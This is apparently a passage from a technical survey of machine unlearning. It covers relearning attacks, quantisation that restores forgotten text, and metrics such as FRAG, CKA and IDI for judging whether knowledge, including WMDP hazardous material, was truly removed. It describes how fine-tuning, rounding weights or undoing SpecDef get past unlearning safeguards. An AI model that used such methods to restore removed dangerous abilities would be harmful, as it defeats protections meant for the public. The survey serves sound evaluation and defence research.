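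Training a student from random weights costs roughly as much as retraining, although nobody has to search the whole training set for Korean. *UNDO*, which stands for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, saves some of that computation by starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is a fresh set of random weights, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it is a random network. In the main comparisons α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so a weight of 0.50 with a random draw of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

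Raising α made models more resistant to relearning but also made the repair longer. The benefit was noticeable at α = 0.2 for Korean, but only at about 0.55 for multiplication and division. The strongest setting matched the retrained model's resistance with 60–80% of the computation that retraining takes, whereas the NeurIPS competition allowed only about a fifth of the retraining time.

The size of the noise mattered less than α, and shrinking the weights without noise (β = 0) could also work. Anyone could reverse the shrinking alone by dividing every weight by 1 − α, so the protection must come largely from the repair, which changes the shrunken weights as the student relearns the permitted material.

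UNDO was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model with about two billion weights. With α = 0.25, it made the model more resistant on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, accuracy on the general test was 25% after repair, no better than guessing. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used in Gemma's original training. In the smaller experiments, repair at α = 0.6 had used 20–35% of the pretraining data. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would take far more computation than they had.

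*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later post by the paper's first author, is more pessimistic. It argues that networks don't store each ability in a separate place, so removing one means rebuilding much of the structure that supports it, and no method that uses little compute is likely to withstand a determined attacker. The post treats heavy damage to the weights as necessary for removal that withstands attack, but not sufficient. It also links the fresh student's resistance with research on "subliminal learning", in which students picked up a teacher's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both had started from the same weights.

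### Recovery from retain data alone

Any language model will eventually learn Korean from Korean text, so the experiments above can only compare how quickly models learn it. Siddiqui and colleagues got a clearer result by fine-tuning unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning lasted ten epochs at a low learning rate.

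Accuracy returned from around 50% to nearly 100% for methods including SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, which pushes a network's internal activations on the forget set away from their original values. The retrained model stayed slightly below 50%. Since the retain set contains none of the forgotten pictures and did not help the retrained model, the difference must come from something that unlearning left in the weights.

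Nobody has established why this happens. Recovery was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on test pictures that the model had never seen, so it seems to depend partly on returning to the original training data. One guess is that training on the retain set may pull the weights back towards those of the original model, which fit both the retain set and the forget set, and so restore the forgotten pictures.

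The length of the unlearning run also matters. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten pictures for two methods, before and after ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set. The original training took 300 epochs.

| Unlearning method | Epochs of unlearning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| The same | 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% |
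| The same | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| Adding noise to all weights, then fine-tuning on the retain set | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| The same | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Fine-tuning on the retain set is used here both as an unlearning method and as the test, but the test omits weight decay.

The results with added noise fit the claim in *Bitter Lessons* that resistance requires damage, but they are evidence against its claim that resistance must take a lot of compute. One epoch of training was enough to stop most of the recovery. The noisy models were less accurate on new pictures, at about 90% after the test, compared with about 93% for the models unlearned by fine-tuning with weight decay. However, these are small image classifiers, and the noisy models still recovered more than the retrained one.

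#### Why typical pictures show no contrast

Siddiqui and colleagues chose atypical pictures using published scores for how reliably networks classify each picture when it is missing from their training data. With typical pictures, the test finds no meaningful difference between unlearned and retrained models. A retrained model already classifies almost all of them correctly because they resemble other aeroplanes in the retain set, so an unlearned model that reaches 100% does essentially no better. Random selections gave a similar result because most pictures are typical.

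This means that accuracy cannot show whether typical pictures have been erased from the weights, not that they are easier to erase. The same limit would apply to many deletion requests. Triantafillou and colleagues' retrained face classifiers got 85.6% of the forget set right, so relearning could raise accuracy above theirs by at most 14.4 points.

In another version of the test, the forget set was 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. Siddiqui and colleagues added up to 100 of them to the fine-tuning data and measured accuracy on the rest. The retrained model's accuracy stayed very low, because learning one unusual picture helps little with another. Many unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

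The contrast was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised the SCRUB model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. An output test would have detected the failure before the fine-tuning, when the SCRUB model's accuracy was 18 points above the retrained model's.

SCRUB was among the easiest methods to reverse, but a simple membership inference attack on CIFAR-10 did not detect this. The attack was 51.6% accurate against SCRUB and 52.2% accurate against the retrained model, where 50% is chance. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a stronger attack might have done better.

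### Rounding the weights

*Quantisation* rounds a model's weights to a small number of allowed values, without any training. Companies use it to reduce the memory that language models need and make them cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it can also undo unlearning. They used MUSE, a benchmark whose forget sets are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that also tried to preserve performance on the retain set kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits each.

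The table shows how closely each model's continuation of a passage from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an alternative to gradient ascent that trains the model to treat the forgotten text as a bad answer.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
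| Gradient ascent + training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + matching the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + matching the original on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed little, but rounding to 4 bits brought back much of the text in three of the four unlearned models. The retrained model's score hardly changed, so the rounding exposed information already in the unlearned models' weights. Results were similar for questions about the news articles. At 4 bits, the four unlearned models scored between 50 and 54, close to the original model's 54.4 and well above the retrained model's 36.0. Two of them had scored below the retrained model at full precision, so an output test at that precision would not have detected the problem.

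#### Why rounding can restore knowledge

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the small size of the changes that unlearning makes. Quantisation to N bits replaces a weight w with

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group)/2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, quantized weights can only take values 0.1 apart at 4 bits and 0.00625 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 0.319 and 0.331, so the change survives. Unlearning usually makes small changes because researchers use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model. The peak learning rate in MUSE was a thirtieth of the one used to train Llama 3 8B.

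*QUAIL* (2026) adds that a change smaller than half a step often leaves a weight's rounded value the same. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of size δ disappears with probability 1 − δ/Δ, which is 90% in the 4-bit example. The other 10% of weights jump by a full step, ten times the original change. On average, the rounded weights move as far as the unrounded ones, but in a few large jumps. Rounding replaces a coordinated adjustment with a much noisier one, so it is only partly right to say that rounding erases the change.

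Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, place more emphasis on the fragility of the unlearned behaviour. They argue that unlearning stops in a narrow region of weight space, where even a small disturbance restores the forgotten material, while performance on the retain set is much less sensitive. The two explanations are compatible because a small adjustment can be easy to round away and to disturb.

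Both papers suggest remedies. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. After 4-bit rounding, the third unlearned model in the table scored 0.0 instead of 66.0, but the remedy also cut the first model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding of the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updated only selected layers. When used with gradient ascent that also matched the original model on the retain set, this method lowered the 4-bit score on the news questions from 50.9 to 33.0, near the retrained model's 36.0. The score on retained knowledge also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9.

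Some other recent methods also hold up fairly well. The forgetting from *KUDA* (2026) mostly survived at 8 and 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits, where its score for forgotten knowledge rose by 9 points on the news articles and fell by 5 on the novels.

#### Why image classifiers behaved differently

In Siddiqui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed at its unlearned level as quantisation lowered the precision of the weights, until the network stopped working at around 8 bits. They suggest that quantisation is more likely to reverse unlearning in language models because these have so many weights that unlearning barely changes any one of them.

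The number of training steps may also matter. The image classifiers went through 100 epochs of unlearning, or roughly 39,000 steps, at a learning rate equal to the peak rate in MUSE, so each weight had a long time to move. The two results may not conflict, because knowledge returned to the language models at 4 bits but not at 8, and the image classifiers failed before anyone could test them at 4 bits.

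Some of those classifiers still regained accuracy on the forgotten pictures after fine-tuning on the retain set. A model can therefore pass a quantisation test and fail a relearning test, so one test is a poor substitute for the other.

### Who can change the weights

These results matter most when a company releases a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune or compress it. They also matter when a company keeps the weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model, since customers can then change the weights without seeing them. Customers might even restore forgotten material by accident. Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning a language model on seemingly unrelated data brought back knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned.

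The risk also depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a deleted photograph must already have the photograph, so little privacy is left to lose. Siddiqui and colleagues also consider an attacker who has the weights and the retain set but none of the forgotten examples, which they call perhaps more realistic. That attacker could learn something new about the deleted data. For dangerous abilities, the speed of relearning matters in itself, because the relevant text may be public and the attacker wants to save the time and computation needed to teach them to a model.

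Users who can only send prompts to a fixed model cannot run any of these tests, and *Bitter Lessons* accepts that suppression that takes little compute may be enough when the risk is low. But the operator may quantise the model before deploying it. Ordinary users could then retrieve the news articles and novels that came back at 4 bits, even though the full-precision model had passed its output tests. Operators should therefore run those tests on the quantised model that users will reach.

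## Whether distance from the original model predicts relearning

A relearning test takes time and covers only the attacks the tester tries. A score computed from the weights could flag a fragile model in seconds. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed the simplest such score, the L2 distance between the original and unlearned models, after finding that methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better.

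### Distances and barriers in image classifiers

One study measured how far the weights of ResNet-18 classifiers had moved from the original model after unlearning atypical CIFAR-10 pictures. Some methods, such as random relabelling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, had barely moved the weights, and fine-tuning on the retain set reversed their unlearning almost completely. Unlearning by fine-tuning with weight decay, or with a penalty on the weights' absolute values, had moved the weights further, and these models recovered less of what they had unlearned.

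Siddiqui and colleagues also blended each unlearned model's weights and batch normalisation running averages with those of the original, in varying proportions. Accuracy stayed high at every blend of the original and the SCRUB model, but it dropped at intermediate blends for the more resistant methods and for the retrained model.

They then designed three methods to separate the unlearned model from the original:

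- *Weight Distortion* adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Across eleven million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.
- *Weight Dist Reg* lowers the loss on the retain set while increasing the L2 distance from the original.
- *Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT)* builds a barrier. It lowers the current model's loss on the retain set and raises the loss, on both sets, of the model halfway between the current one and the original.

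Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved furthest from the original model and resisted relearning well. CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods but stayed relatively close to the original and resisted relearning less than either. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does. However, CBFT resisted relearning strongly on CIFAR-100, and Weight Dist Reg became easy to reverse on the larger ResNet-34. They attribute the latter to settings carried over from the smaller network.

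The methods most resistant to relearning also had the lowest test accuracy. The table gives results on Imagenette, where the relearning test was again fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Model | Forgotten pictures, before | Forgotten pictures, after | Test pictures, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.5% | 63.5% | 87.3% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 85.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 83.2% |
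| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 83.7% |

Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning here, but before the relearning test it still recognised the forgotten pictures far more often than the retrained model did, so it would have failed an output test.

The evidence is a ranking of about a dozen methods. The methods that moved the model furthest from the original also damaged it most, so the ranking can't separate the effect of distance on relearning from the effect of damage.

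### A distant model that relearns at full speed

Randomly reordering the hidden units in each layer of the SCRUB model leaves its predictions unchanged but typically puts its weights about √2 times their own length away from the original model's. Gradient training commutes with reordering, so the reordered model relearns the forgotten pictures exactly as fast as the SCRUB model does. Distance from the original is therefore not enough to make a model resist relearning. A barrier between the two models is not enough either, because reordering usually creates one, so that blending a network with its reordered copy ruins it, as happened with the four-weight network.

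Optimisation theory suggests why. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, review standard results on how quickly training converges. For a convex loss, a fast gradient method is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε)

steps. Here θ₀ is the starting point, L is a limit on the curvature of the loss, and θ* is a solution, meaning any weights that achieve the lowest loss. In a relearning attack, the original model is roughly one solution, but so is every reordered copy of it. The distance from the original therefore limits how far away the nearest solution can be, but that solution may be much closer. Rosati and colleagues doubt that defenders can gain much by increasing the distance to a solution, because pretrained weights usually start near one.

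Distance could still predict relearning among the unlearning methods people use, because those methods don't reorder units at random. But the counterexample rules out distance as the cause of resistance to relearning.

### Why the original model is a usable reference

An unlearning method starts from the original model's weights and changes them, so each unit in the unlearned model corresponds to the unit in the same position in the original. One can therefore subtract the two models weight by weight without matching their units first. The lack of a barrier between the original and the SCRUB model supports this correspondence, since scrambled units would normally produce a barrier. A retrained model that started from different random weights has no such correspondence with the unlearned model.

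The distance from the original also has no noise floor. A method that does nothing scores exactly zero, whereas its verification error could be about as large as the distance between two retrained models. The distance from the original therefore measures how much the method changed the model, but not whether the change was the right one.

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) measured forgetting along the straight line between the weights of the original and unlearned models, for several language-model methods. Forgetting was not proportional to distance, so equal distances can correspond to very different amounts of forgetting. A model could behave much like the original for most of the way and then forget sharply near the end. On the MUSE benchmark, word-for-word recall of the text fell before knowledge of its content did.

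They also examined the straight line in weight space between unlearned and retrained models. Of the methods they compared, only NPO showed smooth changes in measures of forgetting along this line. Most methods had moved the model away from the original without bringing it into the retrained model's basin.

### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues argue that resistance depends on which weights an unlearning method changes. Their score, the *Forget-Retain Alignment Gap* (FRAG), requires only the two models and 128 short samples each of forget and retain text. Computing it takes 25 seconds for a language model with one billion weights, while their shortest relearning test takes about half an hour.

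In a linear layer, the weight W_ij carries the activation of input channel j to output i. Let f_j be the typical size of that activation in the original model on forget text, and r_j its typical size on retain text. Every weight gets two importance scores:

F_ij = |W_ij| × f_j / r_j

R_ij = |W_ij| × r_j / f_j

(A tiny constant in the denominators avoids division by zero.) F is high for large weights whose channel is more active on forget text, and R is high for large weights whose channel is more active on retain text. If D_ij is the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight, then

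FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity over all the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers.

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's channel has activation 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second weight's channel has activation 1 on forget text and 4 on retain text, so F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Updating only the first weight gives FRAG ≈ 0.998 − 0.062 ≈ 0.94, while updating both equally gives zero. Making either update ten times larger multiplies the distance from the original model by ten but leaves FRAG unchanged.

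FRAG should predict relearning because the gradient for W_ij is proportional to the activation of channel j. If a channel is inactive on retain text, fine-tuning on retain text cannot change the weights that take it as input, so an earlier change to those weights remains. Chen and colleagues note that this argument is local and is weaker when the attacker also has forget text, which reactivates the channel. Fine-tuning might also restore the knowledge through other weights.

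They therefore tested FRAG against the stronger attack, fine-tuning 30 unlearned models on both forget and retain data from TOFU. They measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, which is how readily a model completes the forgotten answers. The table shows Spearman rank correlations with recovery, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. The last two columns leave out Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), their own unlearning method. FRP sets to zero a few per cent of the feed-forward weights, choosing those that are important to forget text and less important to retain text.

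| Models | Distance | FRAG | Distance, without FRP | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRP and FRAG rest on the same principle, so including FRP could make FRAG look better than it is. Without FRP, FRAG's correlation barely changed over the remaining 24 models, while the correlation for distance almost vanished. Distance can be badly misleading. On the larger model, an older pruning method moved the weights by 192 on average and NPO moved them by only 1.5, but extraction strength rose by 0.26 after pruning and 0.20 after NPO.

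Chen and colleagues say that FRAG distinguishes selective updates from dense ones, which spread small changes over many weights, much better than it ranks dense methods among themselves. Their averages are less favourable to FRAG than this suggests. On both model sizes, RMU had the highest FRAG and the most recovery of the four dense methods, while NPO had the least recovery and the lowest or joint lowest FRAG. The strong correlations probably come mostly from the contrast between pruning and dense methods, or from differences between forget sets. Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on TOFU, the cybersecurity part of WMDP and MUSE's news articles, and they want tests on broader benchmarks and larger architectures.

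FRP's resistance came with lower accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge, which fell from 78.8% to 66.8% on Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights.

### Models with nothing to recover

If resistance is measured by the change in accuracy during relearning, a model that never forgot anything can look resistant because it has nothing to regain. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to every feed-forward weight of Qwen2.5-14B. The noisy model's distance from the original was 404, close to FRP's 443. Fine-tuning on retain data lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for FRP, so it looked at least as resistant. But its accuracy before fine-tuning was 56.2%, only slightly below the original model's 58.3%. The noisy model's FRAG score was far lower than FRP's (0.0039 against 0.092) because the noise affected weights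 important to either kind of text equally.

A different score runs into the same problem. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compute the average squared gradient of each weight on forget text, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to that weight, and compare it before and after unlearning. Across 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger shift in sensitivity went with *more* recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65. That seems to contradict the idea that bigger changes protect a model, but the recovery figures explain it:

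- Three methods had hardly changed the model, and it regained at most 0.6 points of accuracy.
- Five had changed its sensitivity on forget text much more than on general text. These models regained between 6 and 30 points.
- Three had damaged the model so badly that it regained at most about 1 point.

Low recovery can mean that the model resisted relearning, that it never forgot, or that it no longer works. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid much of this confusion by comparing accuracy after relearning with that of a retrained model and by also reporting test accuracy.

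### Learning rates and curvature

Siddiqui et al. and Chen et al. ran their relearning attacks at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Rosati et al. tested ten existing defences for language models at rates up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, fine-tuning each model on WMDP's biology material until it answered 60% of the questions correctly or had trained for about 510 steps. All ten reached 60% at some learning rate. The model defended with TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, still answered only 31% correctly after 510 steps at 10⁻⁶ but reached 60% in about 66 steps at 10⁻⁵. A predictor of relearning that works at one learning rate may therefore fail at another.

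The target was harsh, though. One of the ten defences was a model whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its training data, which makes it the closest of the ten to a retrained model. It took the longest to reach 60% at the highest rate, but still did so in about 126 steps. As in the Korean experiment, the useful measure is how much faster the unlearned models learned.

Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, *SpecDef*, that slows relearning by raising the curvature L. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor such as 10,000 and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The rescaled four-weight network, which badly overshot its target at a high learning rate, works in a similar way. When they applied SpecDef with a factor of 10,000 to an unlearned model, fine-tuning made the model diverge within about ten steps at every learning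 rate tested.

SpecDef removes no knowledge, because the model computes the same function as before. Anyone who recognises the change can merge the extra layers back into their neighbours. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers better-hidden versions: an attacker can restore fast training by adding layers, which increases model size only linearly. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a model has lost the material.

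### Which changes relearning reverses

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the same question through internal activations. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text and found the directions in which these varied most. For each direction v, they measured how much of the unlearning a relearning attack had reversed:

recovery = ((h_u − h_r) · v) / ((h_u − h_o) · v)

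Here h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. If unlearning moves an activation along v from 10 to 2 and relearning brings it back to 9, recovery is 7/8, or 87.5%.

Gradient ascent had mostly changed the few directions with the highest variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less in low-variance directions. A linear approximation of training predicts this pattern. After T steps, relearning should reverse a fraction of about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If it reverses 95% of the change in one direction, it should reverse only about 3% in another with a hundredth of the variance.

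To test whether this causes fragility, they removed the strongest directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. On the cybersecurity questions, this cut the accuracy regained in an attack from 17.0 points to 5.7. The choice of directions mattered, since removing the same number of random or medium-variance directions gave 17.7 and 17.4 points. However, about half the reduction came from higher accuracy before the attack, which rose from 20.2% to 25.9%, while accuracy after the attack fell from 37.2% to 31.6%. The reduction also depended on the unlearning method. With RMU alone, the regained accuracy fell only from 26.0 points to 25.1.

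According to both this account and FRAG, the location of a change matters more than its size, and fine-tuning most easily reverses changes to parts of the network that other text also uses.

### Moving the weights to protect deleted data

A short distance from the original creates a separate risk when an attacker holds both models. After a small unlearning step, the difference between their weights is roughly

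−η(g_r − αg_f)

where g_r is the gradient on retain data, g_f the gradient on the forgotten example, η the step size and α the emphasis on forgetting. Maheri and colleagues show that an attacker can filter out much of g_r and search for an image whose gradient matches what is left. The attacker already has a model trained on the deleted data, so the added danger is that the comparison reveals which examples somebody deleted and what they looked like.

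The WARP defence alternates ordinary unlearning with steps that shrink the forgotten examples' gradients and push the weights away from the original. To keep predictions on the retain set nearly the same, WARP finds the main directions of each layer's inputs on retain data, usually enough to cover 95–99% of their variance, and removes those directions from the proposed weight change. For example, if a layer had two input channels and its retain inputs were all of the form (a, 0), WARP could freely change the weights applied to the second channel. Another version uses exact changes of basis, which preserve the output on every input.

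The table shows how well attacks distinguished forgotten CIFAR-10 images from unseen ones. The score (AUC) is the probability that an attack ranks a random forgotten image above a random unseen one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The output attack is U-LiRA.

| Unlearning method | Attack on both models' weights | With WARP | Attack on outputs | With WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.642 | 0.614 | 0.545 | 0.516 |
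| SCRUB | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.526 |
| PGU | 0.659 | 0.533 | 0.636 | 0.631 |
| SalUn | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.725 | 0.661 |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, and PGU projects its updates to limit interference with retained data. WARP helped in every row, but often only slightly. Maheri and colleagues report that it cut the weight attack's advantage by up to 92%. That figure is for PGU, but PGU's scores in the table give a 79% cut in the attack's margin over chance. With SCRUB, WARP slightly helped attackers who accepted fewer than one false alarm in a thousand. Test accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

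In the reconstruction attack, WARP lowered the average similarity between the recovered and real images from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels, though the reconstructions were rough even without WARP.

Whether WARP removes information or hides it depends on the version. An exact change of basis leaves the function intact, so applying one to a finished model can only hide information, and an attacker who worked out the change could reverse it. The version based on retain inputs must have altered the model's behaviour on at least some images, because it weakened an attack that sees only outputs. Maheri and colleagues write that the method "obfuscates the signal of forgotten data", and they leave its effect on relearning to future work. The argument behind FRAG suggests that fine-tuning on retain data should not easily undo changes in directions that retain inputs barely use, but that an attacker who also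 has forgotten examples could move the weights in those directions again.

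## Comparing internal activations

An *activation* is the number that a unit outputs for a given input, so each layer of the face classifier turns a photograph into a list of activations. These lists offer a third way to compare models, between weights and predictions. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing activations because, by a version of the post-processing property, comparing losses can hide differences between unlearned and retrained models. Activations are also much easier to handle than weights. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, while the whole network has about eleven million weights.

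### Centred kernel alignment

The units of two separately trained models don't correspond, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be meaningless. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and others proposed for neural networks in 2019, instead compares how the two models relate the inputs to one another. Let X be a table of one model's activations at some layer, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit, and let Y be the other model's table for the same photographs. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

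CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of photographs' activations in the first model, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices.

Reordering or rotating a layer's units replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The dot products become XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so CKA stays the same and nobody needs to match the units first. CKA also stays the same when every activation is multiplied by the same constant, but it changes when different units are multiplied by different constants. For the inputs 1, 0 and −1, the hidden layer of the four-weight network has a CKA of 1 with its swapped copy and 0.98 with the copy rescaled by 10, although all three networks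 compute the same function. The copy with its last outgoing weight flipped also has a CKA of 1, despite its different output, because that weight comes after the hidden layer.

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer's activations vary independently in two directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and only the lower-variance direction distinguishes the forgotten class from the others. Deleting that direction would still give a CKA of 100/√(100² + 1²) ≈ 0.99995 with the original activations. CKA could therefore miss both a successful removal and a failed one. This gap is serious because Xiao and colleagues found that relearning was least able to reverse changes in low-variance directions.

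A CKA score also depends on the images used to compute it. Two models could have nearly identical activations on retained classes and very different ones on forgotten classes.

### A hundred forgotten ImageNet classes

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used CKA to check nine unlearning methods on a much larger problem than usual. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, then removed 100 of its 1,000 classes at random. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, but compared activations in the last layer before the classifier on three other collections: household and office objects, birds, and a mixture of photographs, paintings and drawings. (They also tested two newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt.)

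The table gives accuracy on new images and CKA with the retrained model, multiplied by 100. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to put each forgotten image in the retained class to which the original model gave the highest probability. DUCK moves each forgotten image's activations towards the average for the nearest wrong class, and contrastive unlearning mixes them with those of retained images.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, retained classes | CKA, objects | CKA, birds | CKA, mixed |
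|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 89.8 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 75.6% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 91.6 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 90.7 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.2% | 73.3% | 85.6 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 65.7% | 68.9 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.3% | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

Pseudo-labelling, DUCK and contrastive unlearning all came within 2.5 points of the retrained model's accuracy. By CKA, however, pseudo-labelling and DUCK were only one to three points closer to the retrained model than the original model was, and contrastive unlearning was further away than the original. The remaining methods all did worse than leaving the model alone.

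Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly changes the final layer. Their evidence is that every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model. But an unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so some extra similarity is expected even if it has forgotten the classes. The retrained model also scores 100 only because it is compared with itself. A second model retrained with another seed would score lower, and without that score it is unclear how much of the original's ten-point shortfall on objects comes from the forgotten classes. Verification error has the same noise-floor problem.

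Two other results support their conclusion better. Accuracy scores fell little when they let the methods change only the final layer. They also classified bird photographs by finding the five most similar photographs in each model's activations. Accuracy was 43.4% with the original model, 36.9% with the retrained model and 43.3% with pseudo-labelling, which suggests that pseudo-labelling kept whatever the network had learned about birds from the forgotten classes.

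Random forget sets make such differences hard to see, because a network that never saw one kind of bird can learn similar features from other birds. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in a test collection. As they increased the number of removed classes from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK still matched the retrained model's accuracy, but their activations became less and less similar to the retrained model's.

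### Measuring information layer by layer

Changing only the last layer can satisfy most output tests. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, set the original model's score for one class to minus infinity, and trained the last layer to reproduce the resulting probabilities. This took 6.2 seconds. The model then misclassified every image of the forgotten class. Compared with five established methods, it came closest to the retrained model under a membership inference attack and second closest in its output probabilities. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han got a similar result by fine-tuning the last layer on a little retained data. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero on three datasets, although all the earlier layers were unchanged.

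To detect this, Jeon and colleagues estimate how much each layer's activations reveal about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. The measure is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. They estimate it as follows:

1. Label each image Y = 1 if it belongs to the forgotten class and Y = 0 if it doesn't.
2. Freeze the network up to a chosen layer, and call that layer's activations Z.
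3. Replace the later layers with untrained ones that output a vector f(Z). Assign a trainable vector, g(0) or g(1), to each label.
4. Train f and g on batches of K images to maximise

   (1/K) Σ_k log[ exp(f(Z_k) · g(Y_k)) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp(f(Z_k) · g(Y_j))) ]

This quantity is large when each image's vector matches its own label better than the other labels in the batch. Its highest value is the estimate of the mutual information I(Z; Y). This process is repeated for every layer of the original, unlearned and retrained models.

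The *Information Difference Index* (IDI) is then

IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

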